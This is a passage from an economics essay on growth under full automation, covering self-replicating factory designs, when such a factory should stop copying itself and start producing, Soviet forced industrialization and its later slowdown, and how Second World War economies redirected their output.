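Advanced computer chips are the obvious example of a possible bottleneck, since only a few companies can make them and new plants take years to build. In a reply to a reader, posted under his username djbinder, Binder argues that chips are too small a part of the capital stock to hold back an economy that already has the right mix of capital, even under pessimistic assumptions about chip prices. Such an economy could make up for long lead times by building more chip plants. But he had not studied the question in detail, and he allows that a chip bottleneck might be hidden within a larger sector. He also assumes that the AI systems need about as much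 computation as human brains. If they needed a thousand times more, he expects growth would be much slower until the cost came down.

A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares sectors by payback time, which is how long a sector's capital must run to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers need. The payback time is about 1.6 years for solar electricity and about ten days for computing. These figures suggest that energy limits growth much more than chips do, but they are averages and don't show how quickly the makers of the most advanced chips could expand. *The AI Industrial Explosion* also says that chips and robots might limit growth more than energy, because their supply chains are long and hard to analyze from basic physics.

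The estimates assume full automation. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder about them, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, commented that they show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. That seems right, because the input-output tables can show how fast machines could multiply without workers but contain no evidence on whether AI and robots will be able to do all the work. *The AI Industrial Explosion* accepts that economists who predict slow growth may be right if they are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen.

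Binder does not think that a few tasks machines can't do would change much. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labor ran short. He expects that machines would probably be able to do the last task too by then. The twentyfold figure holds only if the remaining task takes a twentieth of today's labor and nearly everyone can learn it. If it is a specialized job that only one worker in a thousand can do, such as maintaining the machines that make advanced chips, production could stall long before that point.

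## Self-replicating factories: when to copy and when to produce

The owner of a factory that could build copies of itself would face the reinvestment decision in its simplest form, which is how much of the factory's output to put into more copies instead of products for outside use. This share is called the replication fraction. Engineers have sketched such factories for decades, mostly for the Moon, and in the main designs the factory copies itself first and makes products later.

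### A factory made of lunar soil

John von Neumann, whose growth model dates from the 1930s, began to study self-reproducing machines in the 1940s. He imagined a robot in a sea of spare parts. It reads instructions from a tape, picks up parts until it finds the ones it needs, and joins them into a second robot. Then it copies the tape into the new robot and switches it on. He later worked out a mathematical version on a grid of cells, each with 29 possible states, and proved that a pattern of cells could construct a copy of itself.

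Von Neumann's robot is supplied with ready-made parts. A NASA summer study in 1980 examined whether a factory could make its own parts from raw soil. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the resulting design. A spacecraft lands a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon, and over the first year robots unpack it into a solar-powered factory 120 meters across. Chemical plants then extract metals and other materials from the soil, other machines shape them into parts, and robots assemble the parts. The factory makes 100 tons of its own components a year, enough for one copy.

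The team assumed a one-year copying time, then estimated that this pace would require 63 to 146 tons of equipment, which is consistent with a 100-ton seed. It also counted each working year as two calendar years in its growth table, probably because a solar-powered factory would stand idle during the two-week lunar night.

After ten working years, including one for setup, there would be 512 factories if each copy started work only when complete, but the equivalent of about 12,400 if every part started work as soon as it was ready. Freitas and Merkle (2004) explain in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that finished parts help to build the rest, so with the same productivity the number of factories grows by a factor of 2.72 in each copying period instead of doubling. The growth formula for an AK economy assumes this faster case.

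The NASA study also included plans for when to stop copying. In von Tiesenhausen and Darbro's design (*Self-replicating systems*, 1980), each factory makes three copies and then makes only products. If it builds all three at once, there are 40 factories after nine copying periods. If it builds them one after another, there are 326, because the first copy can start copying while the original is still building the second. In the other NASA design, a single factory grows until its capacity meets demand, and then makes products until demand rises again.

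### Closure

A self-replicating system's closure is the share of its parts, materials and energy that it can supply itself. Freitas and Gilbreath cite early studies of space manufacturing that found 90 to 96 percent closure attainable. Earth would supply the rest as "vitamin parts", light items that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

Even a small gap in closure can limit growth, because the imports needed grow with the number of factories. At 95 percent closure, each 100-ton copy needs 5 tons from outside. If suppliers can send only 100 tons a year, the factories can build at most 20 copies a year, no matter how many there are, and growth stops being exponential.

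| Closure | Imports per copy | Total imports to reach 1,024 factories | Copies per year with 100 tons of imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tons | 10,230 tons | 10 |
| 95% | 5 tons | 5,115 tons | 20 |
| 99% | 1 ton | 1,023 tons | 100 |
| 100% | none | none | no limit from imports |

The *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* describes a 37-ton lunar plant that copies itself in 90 days with about 4 tons of parts from Earth, so its closure is about 89 percent. If the plant and all its copies kept copying themselves for four years, the last round alone would need about 131,000 tons from Earth.

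Measuring closure by weight also understates the problem, because vitamin parts are expensive. If they cost ten times as much per ton as the factory's own output, and the factory sells products to pay for them, a copy at 95 percent closure costs 1.45 times as much as one at full closure. In the standard example without wear, this lowers growth from 70 to 48 percent a year.

Full closure is possible in principle, but the last few percent are the hardest. Freitas and Gilbreath calculate how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each ton of output. A factory built from the 84 chemical elements that US industry uses would need 2,984 tons for full closure, while one designed around 18 elements would need only 45 tons. Both could reach 90 percent closure with 14 tons or less. Designing machines around common materials therefore helps much more than digging faster.

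Parts raise a similar problem, since a machine added to make a missing part may contain other parts that the factory can't make. The list of machines stays finite only if each missing part leads, on average, to less than one new missing part. Freitas and Gilbreath point out that human-run industry as a whole clearly meets this condition, but they did not know how small a self-sufficient system could be.

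### Later designs

In 1995, the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a version of this idea for the desert. Small robots called auxons would scrape up topsoil, extract metals and silicon from it in electric furnaces, and build more auxons and solar panels. According to Freitas and Merkle, each robot would weigh about 20 kilograms and the population would double every three to six months. Lackner and Wendt showed that ten common elements could supply all the chemicals for the furnaces, but they did not show that those elements could supply everything in the robots, tracks and chip plants.

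Once the colony reached its planned size, all of its capacity would go to generating power, desalinating water or removing carbon dioxide from the air. Bass reports in *Robot, Build Thyself* that a colony the size of a football field would double every six months and could cover the continent in ten years. Those figures are inconsistent, because ten years allows only 20 doublings, which would cover about 5,600 square kilometers. Covering North America would take about 32 doublings, or 16 years. At the fastest pace that Freitas and Merkle report, it would take eight years.

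Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2013), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, start with equipment that cannot copy itself. About 7.7 tons of machines from Earth build a cruder, heavier second generation out of lunar materials, and later generations become steadily more capable. Lunar factories make 90 percent of their electronics in the third generation and all of them in the sixth. Without local chip production, the mass of chips shipped from Earth would grow exponentially.

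In Metzger and colleagues' model, 41 tons of landed equipment grow into 40,000 tons of industry at full speed, with a new generation every two years. At half speed, 12 tons grow into 156. Most output goes into building the next generation, but 120 tons of material from the fifth generation go into spacecraft that will carry a 72-ton seed to the asteroid belt. They expect the industry to triple every year after that.

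These results depend heavily on how fast the machines make parts. The full-speed case assumes each 3D printer makes 0.5 kilograms an hour, but commercial printers made 0.10 to 0.15. At the lower speeds, a generation could take as long as ten years. Metzger and colleagues suggest casting the parts in printed molds instead, which should be much faster.

| Design | Mass | Doubling time | Closure | Use of output |
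|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA lunar factory | 100-ton seed | 1 working year | 100% possible, 90–95% perhaps cheaper | Grow to meet demand, then make products |
| Auxons | About 20 kg per robot | 3–6 months | Not shown in full | Grow to a planned size, then supply power and water or remove carbon dioxide |
| Lunar bootstrapping | 12–41 tons landed | About 8 months once mature | Rises to 100% | Build up industry, then spread to the asteroids |

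### When to switch from copying to producing

Suppose the owner of a self-replicating factory wants as much total product as possible by a date T and has no use for the factory afterward. Machines do not wear out, and each produces A units of output a year. If the owner uses a unit of output at time t to build a machine, that machine can make A(T − t) units of product before the deadline. If the owner keeps the unit as product, it counts as one. Copying is better as long as A(T − t) is greater than 1, so the owner should use all output for copying until

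t = T − 1/A

and then make only products. Calculus gives the same answer. A factory that starts with K₀ machines and copies until time t has K₀e^(At) machines, which then make a total of

Q = AK₀e^(At)(T − t)

This total is largest at t = T − 1/A, where it equals K₀e^(AT − 1). In the standard example without wear, the switch comes 1/0.7, or about 1.4, years before the end. The table shows what 100 machines could make in ten years.

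| Plan | Total product |
|---|---|
| Never copy | 700 |
| Use half of output for copying throughout | 3,200 |
| Use 83% for copying throughout (the best constant share) | 6,800 |
| Copy for 7.6 years, then produce | 34,100 |
| Copy for 8.6 years, then produce | 40,300 |
| Copy for 9.6 years, then produce | 24,400 |

The best plan produces nearly six times as much as the best plan with a constant reinvestment share. Switching from copying to producing a year too late reduces total output by 40 percent, while switching a year too early reduces it by 16 percent, so an owner who is unsure of the timing should lean toward switching early.

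With the standard example's 10 percent depreciation, the switch comes slightly earlier, about 1.5 years before the end, because a new machine takes longer to earn back its cost. Construction time matters more. If a machine takes six months to start working, the owner has to begin building the last ones six months sooner.

Hall, in *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, solves the related problem of finishing a job of fixed size as soon as possible. If copies start work only when complete, the owner should stop copying when the machines' combined size reaches 69 percent of the job's size. Production then lasts 1.44 doubling times, as in the deadline problem. Hall's example is a hypothetical molecular robot that, working alone, would need over 600 years to build a more complex machine. If it first copied itself for 17 generations, the whole job would take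 about three weeks.

### Steady needs, crowding and unknown deadlines

Users may not be willing to wait until the end. Suppose they need 35 units a year from the start, half of what the 100 machines can make. Fifty machines can supply that permanently, while the other 50 copy themselves at full speed. After five years there are about 1,700 machines, and the users' 35 units take only 3 percent of output. Total product over ten years is about 20,500 units, roughly half of what it would be without the early deliveries, which is equivalent to losing one doubling.

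Promising users a fixed share of output reduces total product much more. If they receive at least half at all times, total product is only about 3,900. In both cases, it is still best to stop copying 1/A years before the end.

Crowding is a reason to stop copying earlier. If a new machine adds only half as much output as before, because sunlight or ore is running short, it needs 2.9 years instead of 1.4 to earn back its cost. Space can also run out. Freitas and Gilbreath report a geometric argument that tightly packed factories soon have free neighboring sites only at the colony's edge, so growth becomes quadratic instead of exponential. In a square of 10,000 factories, only 396 are on the edge. If the others cannot send parts outward, they might as well make products, and the replication fraction falls to about 4 percent even if the owner would rather keep copying. Freitas and Gilbreath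 expect that transport routes through the colony could prevent this.

Suppose the deadline is unknown. Demand for the product has the same risk of ending at all times and will last ten more years on average. A new machine would then make seven units of product on average, so copying looks better than keeping one unit now. But if demand continues for another year, it is still expected to last ten more, so an owner who follows this reasoning never makes any product. (If demand were expected to last less than 1.4 years, the same reasoning would favor production immediately.) The owner needs some other reason to stop copying, such as a fixed target size, as in Lackner and Wendt's plan, or a preference for having products sooner.

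### How fast the first robots could copy themselves

The best time to switch from copying to producing depends on how quickly machines can reproduce their own value. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate this speed for robots built with current physical technology and controlled by abundant, capable AI.

One estimate of the doubling time compares what factories make with what they cost. US manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so the capital took about two years to produce its own value. This figure is too optimistic because human workers account for roughly half the cost of producing capital, but Davidson and Hadshar think running factories day and night would more than make up for that. They also expect better management by AI to shorten the time by a factor of two to four, and conclude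 that robots could double in about a year or less.

The two-year figure is strictly a payback time, 1/A. If new capital started work at once and helped build more, the stock would double in about 1.4 years. But manufacturing data leave out the mines and power plants that factories depend on, so the economy-wide estimates based on input-output tables are more reliable.

The other method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so if it costs $100,000 it pays for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar raise this to between one and two years, because a robot population that doubles quickly needs new factories, and building them quickly is expensive. Savings on human planning and design bring the estimate back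 to about a year or less. They give this method less weight, which is reasonable because it values a robot's work at today's wages, and those wages reflect a scarcity of workers that the robots would end.

Davidson and Hadshar present their analysis as a rough research note. In the main text they estimate that the first doublings would take "on the order of a year", but in the appendix they end with "a few years". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. They expect growth to accelerate as production experience makes robots cheaper, and the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot population. Faster copying would also shorten the final production phase. If A doubled to 1.4, the switch would come only about 0.7 years before the end.

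### What engineers have built

Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro's work also led to a four-step program of demonstrations. In the first step, a robot would assemble a copy of itself from supplied parts, and the copy would have to do the same. In the second, the robot would also make other products. In the third, it would make its own parts from metal bars and sheets, and in the fourth, it would start from ore and soil.

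As of 2026, nobody has built a factory that completes the last step. Researchers built simple devices that copy themselves from prepared parts as early as the 1950s, and Freitas and Merkle describe a later robot experiment in which parts of a copy started working before the whole was complete. The RepRap project designs 3D printers that print parts for more printers, but people assemble the printers. RepRap's *Doubling time* describes a scheme in which each person assembles one printer, prints two more sets of parts and mails them to two other people.

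Industry has come closer to self-replication in scale than in closure. Freitas and Zachary (1981) report that the Japanese company Fanuc planned a plant where robots would build other robots, with 100 supervisors and output of about $70 million in its first year. Such a plant still buys materials and components from the rest of the economy. Full automation is also difficult within a single plant. In a discussion of the post *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, a commenter describes a former employer that had tried for more than a decade to fully automate its production. Its machining cells often ran for six hours or more without help, but the company still needed people to keep them going.

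## Soviet industrialization and the limits of forced saving

A country can use its steel and machinery to build more steel mills and machine plants, although no factory has yet copied itself starting from ore. The Soviet Union did this on a large scale after its first Five-Year Plan began in 1928. The government raised investment far above its earlier share of output, and apart from the 1940s the economy grew by more than 5 percent a year until about 1970. Growth then slowed, even though the country was investing a larger share of its output than ever.

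### How the state raised the investment share

In 1928 the Soviet Union had little equipment and more farm workers than its farms needed. Agriculture employed 87 percent of workers but produced only 48 percent of output, according to *New Russian Economic History* (Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich, 2022). Investment rose from 8 percent of output in 1928 to over 20 percent by the mid-1930s, according to estimates by Richard Moorsteen and Raymond Powell that Robert Allen uses in *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy* (2001).

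Food was the main obstacle to investing more, because new industrial workers had to eat. Under the New Economic Policy (NEP) of the 1920s, peasants farmed for themselves and sold their crops on a market, so they could keep their grain if the price was low. The economist Evgenii Preobrazhensky had proposed making peasants pay for industry through low farm prices and high prices for manufactured goods. From late 1929 the state forced peasants into collective farms, which had to deliver fixed quantities of food at low official prices. In the economic model in Allen's *A Multi-Sector Simulation Model of Soviet Economic Development* (1997), these deliveries made up about 80 percent of what farms supplied. Peasants could sell the rest on legal farm markets.

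The state then sold food and clothing to consumers at much higher prices and kept the difference as a turnover tax, which financed the investment boom. Cities rationed bread and other staples until the mid-1930s. Even after rationing ended, households accumulated cash, which some historians take as a sign that there was too little to buy. This saving is "forced" because taxes, low official prices or empty shops make people consume less than they would choose to.

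Planners sent much of the new steel and machinery back into heavy industry. They gave factory managers output targets and bank credit to meet them, even if the factories lost money. Economists call this a soft budget constraint. It led managers to hire workers a profit-seeking company would have turned away.

During collectivization, the state deported peasants whom it classed as rich, and in 1932–33 it went on collecting grain while people starved. Most estimates of deaths in the famine fall between 5 and 9 million, with the worst losses in Ukraine and Kazakhstan. In *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution*, a summary of his 2003 book *Farm to Factory*, Allen calculates that the country had about 2,020 calories of food per person per day in 1932, almost exactly as much as in 1929, when there was no famine. He concludes that the state's distribution of food caused the famine.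 Farm output fell further in 1933, so the comparison may miss the worst months.

The measured investment share depends on which prices statisticians use. The turnover tax inflated the prices of consumer goods, which made investment look like a smaller part of output. Abram Bergson, who produced the standard Western estimates of Soviet income, therefore removed such taxes from his prices. Machines were also scarce and expensive in 1928 and became relatively cheaper as factories made more of them. If investment is 8 percent of output at the later prices, and the volume of investment goods then grows 3.5-fold while everything else grows by 15 percent, the share rises to 21 percent. If machines were twice as expensive relative to other goods at the earlier prices, the same growth would raise the share from 15 to 35 percent. Estimates for later years also differ. Allen puts investment at 22 percent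 of output in 1950, while *Life Cycle of the Centrally Planned Economy* (Popov 2006) puts it at 15 percent.

### Fel'dman's model

Fel'dman's 1928 model, which Domar restated for Western readers in 1957, explains why planners gave priority to heavy industry. The model has two sectors, one making capital goods and the other consumption goods. Each sector's output is proportional to its capital, and a machine installed in one sector can't move to the other. *Simple Equations of the Fel'dman Model* (2019) notes that the model assumes both sectors can always find enough labor.

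Planners choose α, the share of new capital goods that goes to the capital-goods sector. If a unit of capital there makes *a* new units a year, that sector's growth rate after depreciation is

g = αa − δ

Consumption eventually grows at the same rate, because the capital-goods sector equips the consumer industries too. If capital is equally productive in both sectors, the reinvested share of total output approaches α, which gives the AK growth formula, g = sA − δ.

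In the standard example, 25 machines make capital goods and 75 make consumption goods. With α at 25 percent, everything grows by 7.5 percent a year. The table shows how consumption changes if planners raise α.

| Year | Consumption, α = 25% | Consumption, α = 50% | Consumption, α = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| 2 | 61 | 56 | 50 |
| 5 | 75 | 74 | 62 |
| 7 | 87 | 100 | 92 |
| 10 | 108 | 175 | 218 |

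At 75 percent, consumption falls for two years because consumer industries receive too few machines to replace those that wear out. It passes its starting level in the fourth year, and by the seventh it is higher than it would have been at 25 percent.

If machines could switch between sectors, raising the reinvested share from 25 to 50 percent would cut consumption by a third at once, but consumption would catch up in less than three years. In Fel'dman's economy, where machines can't switch, consumption doesn't drop suddenly but takes more than five years to catch up. Planners also can't raise the reinvested share to half of output immediately, because the country first has to build the plants that make machines. With α at 50 percent, the share reaches only 42 percent after five years.

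Allen later estimated that Soviet planners raised α from about 7 percent in the 1920s to 23 percent in the mid-1930s. Fel'dman had recommended a more gradual course. According to *Foundations of Soviet Strategy for Economic Growth*, a collection of Soviet economic writings from the 1920s, he urged policy makers to make better use of existing capital until they could enlarge the capital-goods sector.

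### How much did forced saving achieve?

Allen built a model of about 50 equations on Fel'dman's framework, adding agriculture, services and migration to the cities. He then changed one policy at a time to see how large the economy would have been in 1939. GDP in 1928 was 201 billion rubles at 1937 prices.

| Policies | GDP in 1939 |
|---|---|
| Investment pattern of the 1920s, profit-seeking employers | 241 |
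| With priority for heavy industry | 290 |
| With soft budgets as well | 348 |
| With collectivization as well | 365 |
| Actual GDP | 345 |

In this model, priority for heavy industry and soft budgets each raise GDP by about 20 percent, while collectivization adds only 5 percent. Allen concludes that the Soviet Union could have industrialized almost as fast without collectivization. But the model can't show that collectivization helped at all, because it overestimates actual GDP by 6 percent for the full set of policies, which is more than the estimated benefit of collectivization.

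Two of Allen's assumptions deserve caution. He assumes that without collectivization farm output would have been 51 percent higher in 1933 and still 16 percent higher in 1939, which makes the alternative look good. He also assumes that productivity rises automatically with the capital stock. This favors every policy that increases investment, because hastily built factories cannot be less productive in his model.

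Cheremukhin, Golosov, Guriev and Tsyvinski addressed that possibility with a different method. They applied a standard growth model with two sectors, agriculture and everything else, to data for 1885–1913 and 1928–40. They measured "wedges", the gaps between how people and companies would behave in a frictionless market and how they actually behaved. A large gap between farm and factory wages, for example, suggests that something kept workers from moving. They then projected the Tsarist wedges and productivity trends forward to estimate how Russia might have developed without Stalin's policies.

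Both studies find that the main Soviet contribution to growth was moving labor and capital from farms to factories. But Cheremukhin and his coauthors find that productivity fell below its earlier trend, by about 10 percent in agriculture and 7 percent in manufacturing. By 1940 these losses had offset most or all of the gain from moving labor and capital. In the Broadstreet blog article *What Did Stalinist Industrialization Accomplish?*, they write that the Soviet economy did only slightly better than a continuation of Tsarist trends. Zhuravskaya and colleagues, whose survey shares an author with that research, conclude that it did no better than those trends.

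Output does not measure what people gave up. In *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?*, Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues estimate that Stalin's policies reduced welfare by the equivalent of 24 percent of consumption from 1928 to 1940 and raised it by 16 percent afterward. Over a lifetime, a person born in 1928 would have lost the equivalent of 1 percent of consumption, without counting political repression. The later gain is the delayed benefit in Fel'dman's model, but it came too late to compensate the generation that bore the earlier loss.

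The result also depends on how fast productivity would have grown if the NEP had continued. At 0.5 percent a year, as under the Tsars, Stalin's economy would have caught up with the NEP economy by the end of the 1930s. At 2 percent, as in Japan at the time, the NEP economy would have been far ahead.

Historians disagree about whether consumption fell. Bergson found that consumption per person declined and did not return to its 1928 level until around 1950. Allen found that it rose by about a quarter in the 1930s. Wages bought less in most urban jobs, but millions of peasants moved to cities, where even the lower wages let them consume more than they had in their villages. Other historians think Allen overestimates how much food was left for people to eat. In any case, the Soviet Union could expand investment and consumption together only as long as it had underemployed farm workers to move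 to cities.

### Why growth slowed while investment rose

Economists call growth "extensive" when it comes from adding more capital and labor rather than from getting more out of each unit. The next table gives annual growth rates in percent from the economist Gur Ofer, which Allen reproduces. Productivity here is the part of output growth that growth in capital, labor and land does not explain.

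| | 1928–40 | 1950–60 | 1960–70 | 1970–75 | 1975–80 | 1980–85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Capital | 9.0 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Labor | 3.3 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Productivity | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.5 |

Investment, s in the growth formula, rose from 22 percent of output in 1950 to 35 percent in 1989, by Allen's figures. But capital grew much faster than output throughout, and their growth rates imply that output per unit of capital, A in the formula, fell by about 70 percent between 1950 and 1985.

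Martin Weitzman proposed in 1970 that the country had run short of workers to operate its machines. He estimated an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of about 0.4, which means that capital is a poor replacement for workers. His production function has the form

Y = B(0.639K^(−1.48) + 0.361L^(−1.48))^(−1/1.48)

where B is a constant. If an economy starts with one unit of capital and one of labor and keeps its workforce fixed, doubling the capital raises output by 43 percent. A second doubling adds 21 percent and a third adds 9 percent. No amount of capital can double output. With an elasticity of one and the same initial importance of capital, every doubling would add 56 percent.

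Allen tested this explanation by putting Weitzman's equation into Solow's growth model with the actual Soviet investment rates. The simulation produces rapid growth followed by stagnation, and its GDP per person for 1989 is within 10 percent of the actual figure. Other evidence shows a labor shortage directly. The share of first-shift factory jobs left unfilled rose from 1 percent in 1960 to 12 percent in 1985, and a Soviet planning official reported in the 1970s that 10 to 12 percent of new capital stood unused for lack of workers.

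Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, reached a similar conclusion with more data. They found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world given the country's levels of investment and education. They attributed this to a low elasticity of substitution, which they estimated at 0.37, and found that productivity growth had been steady. Extensive growth could not fully explain the poor performance, because Japan and South Korea had relied on it just as much.

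In *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, Beare (2008) found an error in Easterly and Fischer's statistical work. Their equation let the level of technology jump at the start of each decade, when only its growth rate should have been allowed to change, as Saul (2017) explains in the seminar slides *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?*. Beare's correction raises the elasticity of substitution to 0.75, with a much wider margin of error, and shows technical progress slowing from 2.9 percent a year in the 1950s to slightly below zero in the 1980s. Easterly and Fischer accepted the criticism but still found a low elasticity and declining productivity growth in a revised model.

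Saul estimates 0.69 using different data on output and labor. Nakamura (2015), in *Productivity versus elasticity*, estimates about 0.25 and finds that productivity growth fell as well. All of these estimates are below one, so a shortage of workers probably lowered the return on Soviet capital, but they differ too much to show how much of the slowdown it caused.

### Waste, incentives and the military

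Allen doubts that Soviet technology made it unusually hard to replace workers with machines. Japan also raised its investment share above a third and kept growing. He argues that the low elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is a statistical illusion, because money spent on useless projects looks the same in national data as money spent on machines without workers.

The main evidence is that some industries gained much more output from added capital than others. From 1975 to 1985, electricity generation increased its capital by 70 percent and its output by 50 percent. Steel and other iron-based metals increased their capital by 55 percent and their workforce by 9 percent, but output rose by only 10 percent. Planners had begun to modernize cramped old steel plants, and modernizing them cost 55 percent more per unit of added capacity than building on new sites. In coal mining,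 62 percent more capital and a quarter more workers yielded only 4 percent more output. Because the metals and coal industries were both adding workers, a lack of workers can't explain their results.

Some of this waste came from the state's heavy spending on remote Siberian deposits as the best mines in the European part of the country ran out. Allen treats this as a planning error, since the country could have imported cheaper materials or used less energy. But the world as a whole can't import minerals, so worsening deposits would lower its return on capital even under good planning.

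Kukić (2024), in *Technical change and the postwar slowdown in Soviet economic growth*, explains the slowdown by both misallocation and the labor shortage. He finds that labor became much more efficient for most of the postwar period, while the efficiency of capital declined, mainly because of buildings. He suggests that labor shortages and poor investment policy left many buildings unfinished, which lowered the efficiency of capital because unfinished buildings count as capital but produce nothing.

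Weak incentives are the most common explanation. Soviet managers earned bonuses for meeting output targets, and switching to a new product or process usually lowered output for a while, so they had reason to avoid innovation. Easterly and Fischer objected that these incentives had existed for decades, so they couldn't explain a sudden drop in productivity around 1970. That objection is weaker if productivity growth had been falling since the 1950s, as Beare's correction suggests and Popov also finds. These incentives may also do more damage as an economy develops. Building the first large steel mills required mostly steel and labor, whereas later growth depended on closing old plants and adopting better methods.

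Military spending grew from 12 percent of GDP in the late 1960s to 16 percent in the early 1980s, by CIA estimates. Spending the increase on investment instead would have raised the investment share only from 36 to 40 percent, which Allen thinks would have made little difference. The military may have done more harm by taking engineers and equipment from civilian research. If this diversion caused the entire fall in productivity growth, avoiding it would have raised output growth in the early 1980s from 2 to 4 percent a year, still slower than in the 1960s. This is an upper limit on the effect, and Easterly and Fischer found only tentative evidence of a modest one.

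### What automation would change

Full automation would remove the labor shortage, because producers could increase both L and K in Weitzman's equation by building robots. Fel'dman's assumption that labor is always available, which was roughly true of the Soviet Union in 1928, would then hold permanently. The Soviet slowdown is therefore weak evidence that growth from accumulation would fade in an economy without workers.

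Misallocation would still matter. If a fraction w of investment adds no useful capacity, growth in an AK economy is

g = (1 − w)sA − δ

In the standard example, an economy that reinvests half its output and wastes half of that investment grows by 7.5 percent a year. An economy that reinvests a quarter and wastes nothing grows just as fast, and its people can consume 75 percent of output instead of 50 percent. A high reinvestment rate is therefore a poor measure of growth unless the new capital is useful. A government could still modernize the wrong steel mills if robots replaced workers, and automation would not give managers a reason to innovate if their bonuses still depended on this year's output.

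Military spending could slow growth more in an automated economy than it did in the Soviet Union, where additional capital produced little by the 1980s. In the standard example, moving 4 percent of output from investment to weapons lowers growth by 2.8 percentage points a year, and the loss does not shrink as the economy accumulates capital.

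## Wartime economies and how fast output can be redirected

Soviet planners took about seven years to shift a little over a tenth of output into investment. In the Second World War, governments moved much larger shares of output to new uses within two years, though mostly to weapons and soldiers rather than productive capital.

### How much output went to the war

Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, compares military spending in six countries as a percentage of national income.

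| Country | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | Largest two-year rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 2 | 11 | 31 | 42 | 42 | 31 points |
| Britain | 15 | 44 | 53 | 52 | 55 | 53 | 38 points |
| Soviet Union | | 17 | 28 | 61 | 61 | 53 | 44 points |
| Germany | 23 | 40 | 52 | 64 | 70 | | 29 points |
| Japan | 22 | 22 | 27 | 33 | 43 | 76 | 43 points |
| Italy | 8 | 12 | 23 | 22 | 21 | | 15 points |

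The Soviet figures use 1937 prices. Weapons later became cheaper and food more expensive, so the share at wartime prices was much lower. Germany's share probably reached three quarters in 1944, and the German and Japanese economies both collapsed soon after their shares peaked. Italy's share never passed 23 percent, mainly because the war cut off its imports of fuel and materials.

Some of these resources came from abroad. *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison, 1988) reports both what four of the countries used for the war and what they supplied themselves, as shares of output after depreciation. Germany and the Soviet Union each used 76 percent in 1943. But Germany supplied only 60 percent from its own output and took the rest from occupied Europe, while the Soviet Union supplied 58 percent and received the rest mostly from the United States. Britain used 57 percent and supplied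 47 percent. The shares that countries supplied themselves are the better guide to what a closed economy could do. The highest among the four was the Soviet Union's 66 percent in 1942, which Harrison doubts it could have kept up for more than a year.

### What happened to consumption and civilian investment

The United States and Britain entered the war with unemployed workers and idle plants. US output grew by about half between 1939 and 1944, and this growth supplied two thirds of the increase in war spending. In Britain growth supplied just over half of the increase, and in Germany up to a third. Factories also ran longer hours. The US War Production Board estimated that metal-products plants were in use almost twice as much in the spring of 1943 as before the war.

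The Soviet Union had no such reserve, and the German invasion cut its output by more than two fifths between 1940 and 1942. Harrison's figures imply that the output left for civilian purposes fell by about three quarters. Part of that fall reflects the loss of territory and its people, but the Soviet Union was also the only main power to suffer mass starvation.

In an essay in Broadberry and Harrison's collection *The Economics of the Second World War* (2020), the historian Richard Overy reports that consumption per person fell by 25 percent in Germany between 1938 and 1942 and by 13 percent in Britain. The German figure may overstate the hardship, because the military budget paid for the food and clothing of millions of soldiers.

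Economic historians disagree about whether American consumption rose during the war. Harrison writes that household consumption kept rising. Price Fishback, in Broadberry and Harrison's collection, finds that consumption per person did not change between 1941 and 1944 at official prices. Those prices don't reflect lower quality, the difficulty of getting rationed goods, or the disappearance of other goods, such as new cars. After correcting for this, Fishback concludes that Americans consumed less throughout the war than in 1940, when the country was still recovering from the Depression.

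Civilian investment fell further than consumption. In Britain in 1943, war spending and civilian consumption each came to about 55 percent of net national expenditure, according to figures in Floud and Johnson (2004), *The war-time economy, 1939–1945*. Together they exceeded the total by a tenth, so the country was drawing partly on its capital and foreign supplies. In the United States, net private investment from 1942 to 1945 was minus $6.2 billion, meaning that private investors did not fully replace what wore out, according to *When the Government Took Over U.S. Investment* (2006), an article from FEE, a free-market think tank. Germany was an exception because its makers of capital goods had enough influence to keep investment relatively high, which Harrison counts as a failure of mobilization.

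### How governments moved the resources

The quickest way to redirect output was to forbid other uses. The US government stopped production of cars, most other consumer durables and civilian housing, and gave the armed forces first claim on materials. It rationed goods including meat, gasoline, shoes, sugar and coffee, and limited prices and wages. Britain went further and assigned workers to industries. In March 1941 Churchill capped the army at two million men so that recruitment would not take too many workers from the factories that supplied it.

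Detailed controls did more to keep production balanced than to speed it up. In the first year of US mobilization, government agencies competed with one another and with private companies for the same materials, and by mid-1942 they had signed war contracts worth more than the total output of 1941. It took 18 months to settle which agency controlled what. The Soviet Union moved even faster in 1941 and 1942 by concentrating on weapons plants, but shortages of steel, coal, electricity and transport soon threatened those plants too. Britain and the United States both built some war factories that stood unused for lack of workers or materials.

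Governments also had to deal with the money people earned but could not spend. The US government raised top income tax rates to about 90 percent and extended income tax to six times as many households. It borrowed much of the rest, partly by selling war bonds to the public, and federal debt more than doubled to 105 percent of GDP. Even with price controls, inflation averaged 5 percent a year by official figures and 9 percent by other estimates.

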